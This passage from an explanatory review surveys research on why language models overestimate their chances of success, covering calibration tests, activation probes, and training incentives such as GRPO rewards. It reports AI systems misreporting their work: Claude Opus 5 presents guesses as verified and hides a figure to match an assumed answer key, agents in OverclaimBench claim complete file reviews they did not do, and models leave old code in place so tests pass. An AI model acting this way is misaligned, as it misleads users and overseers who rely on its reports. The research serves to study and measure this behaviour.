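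The high agreement is good evidence that all three models tended to forecast success, but weak evidence that they misjudged the same tasks for the same reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, so it must have forecast success almost every time. If the other two models each forecast success on 93% of tasks, all three would agree about 86% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

The degree of overconfidence also depended on the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in a finished repair before judging it, the share of failed repairs given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. With this prompt, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

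All of these repairs were hard, and nobody told the models how often they would fail. The models may have estimated their success as if these were the easier tasks they usually solve. That would make their estimates too high across the whole test, just as a bias would, but telling them how hard the tasks were could correct the error.

The job experiment by Barkan and colleagues is a better test of this explanation because it balanced possible and impossible jobs and gave the models feedback. If the models had only been slow to respond to difficulty, their overestimates on the impossible jobs would have offset their underestimates on the possible ones. But every model's average estimate was still above 50% on the ninth contract, even though the instructions had warned that some contracts were very challenging.

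An estimate above 50% after eight contracts can still be reasonable. Suppose a model begins with good grounds for expecting to solve 80% of Python tasks and gives that belief the weight of 20 past results. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be

(16 + 4) / (20 + 8) = 71%.

Reasonable estimates could still be well above 50%, but they should have fallen by about nine points. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly moved, which is harder to justify.

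The choice of tasks may also have contributed. The impossible tasks were ones that every model had failed, so they could include many that look easier than they are, like the surprising quiz questions that fooled people. But a model can learn from its failures to lower all its estimates without knowing which tasks are deceptive.

### When models underestimate themselves

Some cases of underconfidence are what we would expect from noise. Claude Opus 5, for example, underrated its rebuilt programs, but they were so good that it had little room to overrate them. The underconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on easy questions may have the same cause.

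Claude Opus 4.5 is a more interesting exception. When Kaddour and colleagues showed it the first three-quarters of its work on each repair, its average estimate was 17%, although 27% of the repairs succeeded. Noise should push estimates up on tasks this hard, so these seem biased downwards. The evidence is thin, because the success rate from 100 repairs has a margin of error of about nine points either way. But when the model saw the finished repairs, it predicted 61% for the same 27% success rate, so any bias it has must depend on what it is shown.

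Barkan and colleagues found that the gap shrinks in more capable Claude models, which is another sign that the error isn't fixed. The gap can shrink just because success rates rise. A model that kept predicting 80% success would become underconfident once it solved more than 80% of its tasks.

Models could become underconfident in this way if they learn about models' abilities from text about weaker predecessors. This effect would matter more as models improve, but none of these experiments tested for it.

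### A cleaner experiment

The best test would combine the repeated attempts of Suvarna and colleagues with the balanced tasks of Barkan and colleagues. A model would attempt each of several hundred tasks dozens of times. Researchers would use half the attempts to choose three sets of tasks, with average success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. They would use the other half to remeasure those rates, so that lucky runs during selection did not distort the results.

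Researchers would then ask the model for its chance of success on each task, several times and in separate conversations. In one condition, the prompt would contain only the task. In the other, it would also give the model's average success rate on the set, to separate a lasting bias from a mistaken assumption about how hard the tasks are.

| Average estimate | If the errors are noise | If the model misjudges how hard the set is | If the model has a lasting bias |
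|---|---|---|---|
| 50% set, task only | About right | Too high | Too high |
| 50% set, success rate given | About right | About right | Too high |
| 80% set, success rate given | Right or slightly low | About right | Too high |

The 20% set would show how far the estimates fall on hard tasks, but it could not by itself distinguish systematic error from noise, because noise can also make estimates too high there. The spread among repeated estimates for the same task would show how much of the noise is random variation between answers. An error that stayed the same each time would mean the model consistently misjudged that task.

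Suvarna and colleagues already have up to 32 graded attempts by each of three models on 189 tasks. Researchers could select balanced sets from these results and ask the same models for new estimates.

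## Do models miss their limits, or notice them and carry on?

Models may attempt problems they can't solve because they overestimate their chances. They could also have information that they are about to fail or have already failed, and still present an answer as a solution.

Models do both. When given a clear choice, they tend to act on their stated estimates of success, so bad estimates lead to bad decisions. But researchers can often predict failure from a model's internal activity better than the model does when asked, and some models write doubts in their private reasoning that they don't tell the user.

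### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

The best evidence that the models' estimates are at fault comes from the job experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which each model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined a contract. From these answers, the researchers worked out how heavily each model weighed losses against gains. They then checked whether its decisions fitted *expected-utility maximisation*, the standard account of rational choice, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

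Suppose a model treats losing a dollar as twice as bad as winning one is good. This is the error-penalty scheme with λ = 2, so the model should accept a job only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If it believes the chance is 75%, it should accept. If the true chance is 50%, the job is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

on the model's own scale, and it should have declined. The decision was sensible given the estimate, but the estimate was wrong.

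Barkan and colleagues found that all the models behaved roughly like this. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever "true confidence" guides its decisions, but point out that the stated numbers predicted the decisions well. This is only partly reassuring, because the model gave its number before deciding, and a model that has just put its chances at 80% may accept the job to stay consistent. The finding also doesn't show that the number reflected all the information in the model that was relevant to its chances.

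Nor do decisions follow estimates everywhere, since the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested answered almost every hard question despite their stated doubts.

### Finding one's own mistakes

Models that overrate their answers may need outside help to catch their mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it unaided. Other researchers had got better results by giving models outside feedback, such as the output of their code or a calculator's result. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models struggled to find mistakes but could fix them when shown where they were.

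Knowing only that an answer is wrong helps much less, at least in small models. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had two models solve mathematics problems and then revise their answers.

| Share of answers correct | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 60% | 70% |
| Model revises every answer | 57% | 67% |
| Model revises only its wrong answers | 61% | 71% |

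The last row applies only when someone already knows which answers are wrong. Even with that help, the smaller model fixed only about one in 40 of its mistakes. If it made the same revisions when it reviewed all its answers, it also changed about four of every 60 correct answers to wrong ones.

These models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards, but unaided review can also go wrong in much stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports feedback from people who tried the model before its release in July 2026. Some found that it kept reconsidering its answer and rechecking things it had already verified, and others found that it did worse at higher effort settings.

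### How a probe predicts failure

Evidence that models have unused information about their limits comes mostly from probes. As a model processes a question, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. A *linear probe* tests whether a weighted sum of these numbers can separate questions the model gets right from questions it gets wrong.

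Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest kinds. They record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model has produced any of its answer. They then let the model answer, and average the activations separately for the questions it got right and wrong. If these averages are μ_right and μ_wrong, the direction is

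w = μ_right − μ_wrong.

For a new question with activations h, the score is

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the point halfway between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A higher score means that the activations look more like those of questions the model got right.

Suppose there were only two numbers per question instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (4, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 1), so its score is

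(1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7.

The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other subjects. They compared each probe with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor. The predictor learned which questions the tested model tended to get right from a separate model's numerical summary of each question's wording, without access to the tested model's activations.

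On new trivia questions, the outside predictor did slightly better than the probe, so doing well there is no evidence of self-knowledge. When the subject changed, the probe beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 AUROC points on questions about cities, famous people's birth years and Olympic medals, and by 28 to 39 points on simple sums. Some models also answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, mostly on questions with low probe scores.

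This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's chances of success that isn't in the wording of the question. But the outside predictor may just have had a poorer summary of the question. A stricter test would use another language model's activations to predict the first model's success, much as Kadavath and colleagues tested whether each of two models was better at predicting its own successes.

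The trivia probes did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers trained them on. The direction that separates known facts from unknown ones doesn't distinguish the problems a model can work out from those it can't.

### Signals of failure in mathematics

A probe trained on mathematics can find a direction in a model's activations that separates the problems it will solve from those it will fail. Zhang and colleagues tested four reasoning models on competition problems, half of which the model went on to solve. They trained the probes, which were simple linear classifiers, on 80% of the problems, again using activations at the last token of the question. On the remaining 20%, the probes correctly predicted success or failure 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

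The researchers warn that this apparent near-perfect foresight may partly reflect how hard the questions are. The pool mixed problems from AMC, an entry-level American competition, with harder ones from AIME and HMMT. A classifier that could tell the competitions apart would do well even if it had learned nothing about the particular model.

Zhang and colleagues also found signals of failure in the reasoning that the models wrote out. They collected each model's typical confident phrases, such as "So, no mistake", and doubtful ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". They divided the reasoning into stages, 50 for example, and compared how often each kind of phrase appeared. Whenever doubtful phrases outweighed confident ones, the final answer was wrong, in all four models. When confident phrases outweighed doubtful ones, it was right 80% to 98% of the time. For gpt-oss-20b, the balance of phrases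 was already informative 2% of the way through. (The researchers use both kinds of signal to cut unproductive reasoning short.)

Some of this doubt may be a by-product of failure. A model that keeps trying approaches that don't work will keep writing "wait, maybe", and it may run out of tokens before it can answer. Still, the model could refer back to these words, which isn't necessarily true of a pattern in its activations.

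### The model's limits or the question's difficulty?

Any probe can score well by detecting which problems are hard, without detecting anything about a particular attempt. One remedy is to compare two answers to the same question. The ranking probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) subtracts one answer's activations from the other's, which largely cancels out whatever the answers share, including the question's difficulty.

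Yuan and colleagues used a probe that reads a model's activations at the end of its reasoning to separate right solutions from wrong ones. On 200 new mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. The model's own confidence ratings had an AUROC of only 0.67, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in them.

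The difference was much smaller between attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts scored about half a standard deviation higher on the probe's error scale than right ones. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was even smaller, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.54.

The probe was also poor at picking the best of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that really detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.95 should have done far better. Much of what it detected was probably how hard the problem was.

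The evidence that the errors don't show in the text is also weak. On the first step of the reasoning, the probe of the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step reached 0.59. But counting words is a crude way to check mathematics, and the activations also carried information about the question, which the word-based classifier apparently wasn't given.

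### Hidden knowledge or a bad cut-off?

Some information that seems hidden is visible in a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model judges whether answers are right or wrong, and it favours "right" by 3 units when the answer is right and by 1 unit when the answer is wrong. It says "right" whenever this margin is above zero, so it approves every answer. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can still separate the two cases by moving the cut-off from 0 to 2, so a probe that separates them has not shown that the knowledge was hidden.

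According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a shifted cut-off of this kind accounts for most of the gap between what probes detect and what models answer. The probes added only 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC beyond what any correction to the output probabilities could recover. Moving the cut-off didn't fix some tests that used symbols as labels, where the model's preference pointed the wrong way.

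Other experiments have also found information in a model's activations that its answer doesn't reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the model's final layer identified the right value 74% of the time, where chance was 2%. This shows that the activations contained information about the right value, but not that they contained any sign that the model was about to choose the wrong one.

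### When a signal counts as knowledge

Researchers train a probe on a model's internal activations by showing it which of the model's answers were right. The probe learns a pattern that the model itself may have no way to use. Similarly, a blood test can show that someone is short of iron before they know it. The shortage may already make them tired, but it doesn't affect what they say about their iron levels until they get the result.

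A model can reasonably be said to know it will probably fail if it has information about its own chances and that information affects what it says or does in response to some ordinary request, such as a direct question. By this standard, a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model knows, especially if the probe mostly detects hard questions.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the signal they found reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it. Shifting a model's activations away from the direction of error raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and blending in activations from a correct solution lowered accuracy, in one case to zero. But these experiments tried to use the signal to correct wrong reasoning, which is harder than using it to decide whether to answer. Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues pushed it towards low confidence.

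Models also act on such information when they can do something useful with it. In *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer science questions directly or search for help. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they later got wrong than on those they got right. Three of the four were the same sizes as the Qwen3 models that showed no doubt on Countdown when asked only for an answer.

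Searching may have caused some of the errors by turning up misleading material, so the gap could overstate how well the models predicted failure. But the models could also often identify the skills they lacked. When a model searched and still failed, Ye and colleagues compared its description of the missing skill with a diagnosis by a stronger model that was given the solution. If the models had correctly answered every question where the two descriptions agreed, their accuracy would have risen by an average of 14 percentage points.

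### Doubt that never reaches the answer

The clearest cases of a model noticing its limits and carrying on come from Claude Opus 5, because they are in its own words. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training, then summarise the summaries until recurring patterns stood out. Claude models also read about 400 episodes in full, and a person checked the notable claims.

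The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its private reasoning did not support. In one episode, the model had to work out how the diagonal lines on a flat pattern would meet when it was folded into a cube. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the usual answer to such puzzles was B and that, without a clearer picture, it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked.

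Most of the cases involved mathematics. Anthropic calls their number surprising but doesn't say how common they were. The cases come from training, so the rate in ordinary use could differ.

A case from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use looks more deliberate. Opus 5 calculated $3,300 as the answer to a multiple-choice question, but that wasn't one of the options. It guessed that the answer key listed $3,600. It noticed that showing one of the figures in its calculation would expose the mismatch, so it left the figure out and presented $3,600 as the result. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

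Anthropic also looked at what the private reasoning left out, using a tool that translates a model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. It found that when the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes identified them as fabricated. This is weaker evidence than the written reasoning because the descriptions are a program's interpretation of the activations, and because most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5 and had already been flagged as concerning.

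Anthropic's own test of overconfidence did not predict any of this. Opus 5 got nearly full marks, but the test measures whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, so a model can do well on it and still pass off a guess as an analysis.

### Agents' reports of finished work

An agent that reports what it has done doesn't need to predict anything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a test in which 12 models were asked to carry out five kinds of file review, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or checking a collection of proofs. The files were few enough to fit in each model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once, so every model could have opened them all.

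A file counted as opened if the agent, or any helper it had delegated work to, saw even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the missed files.

| Share of all runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
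|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it hadn't opened. A test that counted only explicit falsehoods would have ranked it the most honest of these four models.

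OverclaimBench measures misreporting rather than misjudged ability. The agents could have opened the remaining files or said that they hadn't. They also had access to the record of what they had opened, so they didn't need any insight into their own abilities to report it correctly.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, a pattern that simple miscounting doesn't explain well. An agent could still lose track of one file among many, and Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent.

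Some agents may have relied on a helper's account of what it had read without checking it. In another experiment, Claude models misled users in a smaller share of incomplete runs when the researchers banned delegation than when they required it. But GPT models misled users in nearly all incomplete runs either way.

The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. False claims may be less common in everyday work, because the researchers made the reviews demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce them.

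### False reports that may be honest mistakes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied *false success*, in which an agent says a task is done but the system's state shows it isn't. On simulated customer-service tasks, agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. False success made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. A customer who reports that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent the kind of outside feedback that also helps models correct their reasoning.

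False success was even more common in a set of tasks with personal apps, such as email and shopping, which used older models. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded whether it had succeeded, it recorded a success 76% of the time. (This leaves out types of agent that recorded a success every time they finished.)

These figures compare what agents said with what happened, so they don't show what the agents could have known. Advani also had five language models read the customer-service transcripts and judge whether the task had succeeded. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65 with any wording of the request, largely because confident closing messages misled them. If a model can read the whole transcript and still miss the failure, the agent may have missed it too.

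Real software projects show a similar mix. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when challenged, the most common fault was overstating success.

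In one case, a developer's program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said that this ensured they would exist. But the new code skipped every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the change and may well have believed that it worked, but it was wrong to report a result it had not tested.

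The same study suggests that a current model can often recognise such claims if someone asks. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them, and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, and 93% with more detailed guidance. This doesn't conflict with Advani's result, because Advani's judges were much older models working on different tasks.

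### Apparent success

Another way to find out what an agent knows is to ask it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the trickier parts of large projects that were hard to check, then said they had finished. But when Greenblatt asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said straight away that they had not.

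In one project, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said no.

Greenblatt calls this pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to make work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it. Greenblatt suspects that training rewards this tendency, but doesn't think the models are pursuing a plan to deceive. The behaviour seems to come from a collection of learned habits and from excuses the models make, such as citing time limits that didn't exist.

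Some of this behavior may have more innocent explanations, several of which Greenblatt raises. A model may not understand what a vague instruction requires, or may stop early because it is running out of room in its context window. It may leave old code in place because deleting it is risky, or repeat a false claim because another model's write-up convinced it. Greenblatt's own projects were unusually hard and ran with little supervision, which probably made these problems more common than in typical use.

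When asked directly whether it has finished, a model that has misunderstood the task should insist that it has, while one that could tell its work was incomplete should admit this. The quick admissions are therefore evidence against simple ignorance. But the question may prompt the model to check its work for the first time, in which case it had the evidence all along but had not yet concluded that the work was incomplete.

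Asking a model about problems in its work can also hint that there are some. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, and it repeatedly asked where the issue was. To test how reliable a model's admissions are, researchers could ask the same question after finished and unfinished tasks and compare how often the model says something is missing.

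## Why does training encourage attempts that will fail?

Greenblatt suspects that training rewards models for making work look finished. Each stage of training could make a model less likely to report failure. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example answers. *Preference training* then rewards answers that people like, and *RLVR* rewards answers that pass a program's check.

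The best experimental evidence concerns the rewards in RLVR. Abstentions can almost disappear when they receive the same reward as wrong answers. The evidence about training on example answers and preferences is more limited, and the evidence about pretraining is mostly mathematical. Rewards can't explain everything, though, because models trained with the same rewards sometimes behave very differently.

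### Pretraining text

People usually write about problems they have solved and rarely publish failed attempts, so a model that imitates text may learn that an answer follows a question. This is plausible but expensive to test, because researchers would have to pretrain two models on text that differed only in how often people gave up.

The closest support is a theorem. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They start from an easier task, which is to sort a mixture of true statements and random errors. A pretrained model can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Its mistakes at sorting set a minimum for its mistakes when it writes:

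error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ.

V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the cut-off. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. If a model with δ = 0 missorts 10% of statements about birthdays, then at least

0.20 − 2/364 = 19.5%

of its own responses about birthdays will be wrong.

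A model that always said "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday would make no errors, but it would poorly imitate text in which people mostly give the date. Pretraining pushes the model to give dates about as often as the text does. People who write down a birthday usually know it, but the model may not.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would lower this minimum, because they don't count as facts. This fits the idea that a shortage of recorded failures matters, but only for facts, since a solver can work out a Countdown puzzle it has never seen.

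Pretraining also doesn't seem to make models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. These results cover only one model, from 2023, but they suggest that later stages of training cause much of the miscalibration.

### Example answers

Developers fine-tune models mostly on finished solutions, and there is some direct evidence that this reduces abstention. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 with models trained by reinforcement learning, testing both on factual questions.

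| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 60 |
| 14B, fine-tuned on solutions | 102 | 10.5% | 69 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 59 |
| 32B, fine-tuned on solutions | 76 | 17.5% | 64 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 60 |

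(Shared questions are those that the models under comparison all attempted.)

The models that had only imitated solutions left unattempted more than 90% fewer questions than the ordinary Instruct models did, but they were no more accurate on the shared questions. Models trained with reinforcement learning left almost the same number unattempted. So training on examples can apparently produce this change without any reward.

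This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. DeepSeek built the fine-tuned models from Qwen's pretrained base models, not the Instruct versions, so the rows don't show the same model before and after fine-tuning. The example solutions also came from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models may have copied a habit that rewards had created in R1.

Training examples can also make a model abstain more often. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of correct solutions and refusals, its abstention rate on Countdown rose from 14% to 35%.

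The effect of the examples may depend on whether the model already knows the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced false statements and later increased them. This may be because a model learns to answer regardless of what it knows when it imitates answers it couldn't have given itself.

### Preference training

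In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model will score those answers higher, and the language model will learn to give them. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, but it doesn't test the claim.

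Experiments support the later steps. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality, and that models trained with these rewards overstated their confidence. The paper tested two corrections, one that included confidence scores in the reward model's training and one that adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and kept performance about the same, which is good evidence that the reward models' bias was one of the causes of the overconfidence.

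These results are about the confidence a model states with its answer. A reward model could score "I'm certain it's B" above "perhaps B" without scoring a wrong answer above "I couldn't solve this". Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Tests that reward guessing

The best-known explanation for why models keep guessing after all this training is about how people grade them. The argument by Kalai and colleagues has four premises:

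1. A test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know".
2. The model thinks that at least one answer has some chance of being right.
3. Most of the influential tests work this way.
4. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

The conclusion is that models learn to guess.

Under the first two premises, a wrong answer carries no penalty and a guess has some chance of being right, so guessing is the best policy on any single question. Suppose two models on a leaderboard can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model wins by 64 points to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would lose by 28 to 60.

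The second premise fails if a question has no right answer. A guess then scores zero, the same as an abstention, so the test favours neither.

For the third premise, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked every response right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. In several of the ten, a language model grades the answers and may mark a bluff as correct. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few tests like it can't outweigh the main ones.

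The fourth premise has the least support, even though it needs the most. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much developers' choices depend on these scores, and co-author Santosh Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". Developers could ignore a benchmark score, which isn't itself a training reward. But RLVR often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as its reward, and researchers can test the argument's prediction for that case.

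*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented answers but don't separate them empirically. A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact, or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. The study proposes to separate these causes by comparing questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, so ability can't explain a difference in its behaviour.

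*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects more radically that rewards are irrelevant, because a language model must always produce some continuation and has no mechanism for withholding one. But a model can produce a continuation without giving an answer, and many do so by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues also point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up.

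The models tested by Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept answering even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points. A model that worked out its best strategy would have abstained. Training could still explain the behavior, because a model that had learned to guess when wrong answers carried no penalty might well keep guessing after the rules changed.

Rewards can change how often models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in RLVR and found that this shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

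### How GRPO treats an abstention

Many developers run RLVR with an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each problem, the model samples a group of answers and a program scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores.)

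Suppose a model samples eight answers to one problem. One scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Another gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Group of eight | Scores (correct / abstain / wrong) | Advantage of correct | Advantage of abstention | Advantage of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 5 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
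| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 5 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 abstention, 7 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | – | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 8 wrong | either | – | – | 0 |

Right-or-wrong scoring directly discourages abstaining only on problems the model sometimes solves. On a problem it never solves, every response gets the same score, so the model doesn't change. But a model doesn't learn about each problem separately, so if it learns to say "I couldn't solve this" less often on problems it can sometimes solve, it will probably say it less often on hopeless ones too.

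The last row shows why better scoring may not be enough. If all eight answers are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, even when an abstention would have scored higher. GRPO can only reinforce a response that the model samples. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem. In groups of that size, a model that abstains 1% of the time would produce at least one abstention in about 15% of groups, and one that abstains 0.1% of the time in fewer than 2%.

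### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how ordinary RLVR affects abstention. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, so the result doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

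The researchers then tested the models on questions with no answer. Some came from existing collections, and others were problems the researchers had spoiled, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. After training, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models abstained on 1% or less after training.

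This experiment compares models before and after training, which makes it stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. Like AbstentionBench, though, it measures abstention on unanswerable questions, not on sound problems that are too hard for the model. The models also rarely abstained before this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already answering 70% of word problems that had no answer, so something earlier had made it too willing to try.

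### Ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown

Guan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with problems that do have answers. As a baseline for their own method, they trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown with GRPO, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. An abstention therefore scored the same as a wrong answer.

| Countdown results | Correct | Abstained | Wrong or unfinished | Futile rate |
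|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 63.3% | 7.9% | 28.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 56.4% | 2.2% | 41.4% | 95% |

For every 100 puzzles, the 8B model gave up about 14 fewer times and produced 4 more correct answers and 9 more wrong ones. Its accuracy improved, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, its score fell from 33 to 28.

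The 14B model's result is harder to explain. Its reward depended only on accuracy, yet its accuracy fell by seven points, so the training run may have been unstable.

Training didn't always reduce abstention on other puzzles. On Sudoku, which wasn't part of the training, the 8B model abstained slightly more often after training (13%, compared with 11% before), and the 14B model abstained less often (13%, compared with 19%). The 8B model may have learned something about Countdown more than a general tendency to attempt puzzles.

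### When a reward pays for bluffing

RLVR is supposed to reward only what a program can check, but some claims are hard to check. For example, tests can prove that code has a bug but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when training rewards such claims anyway.

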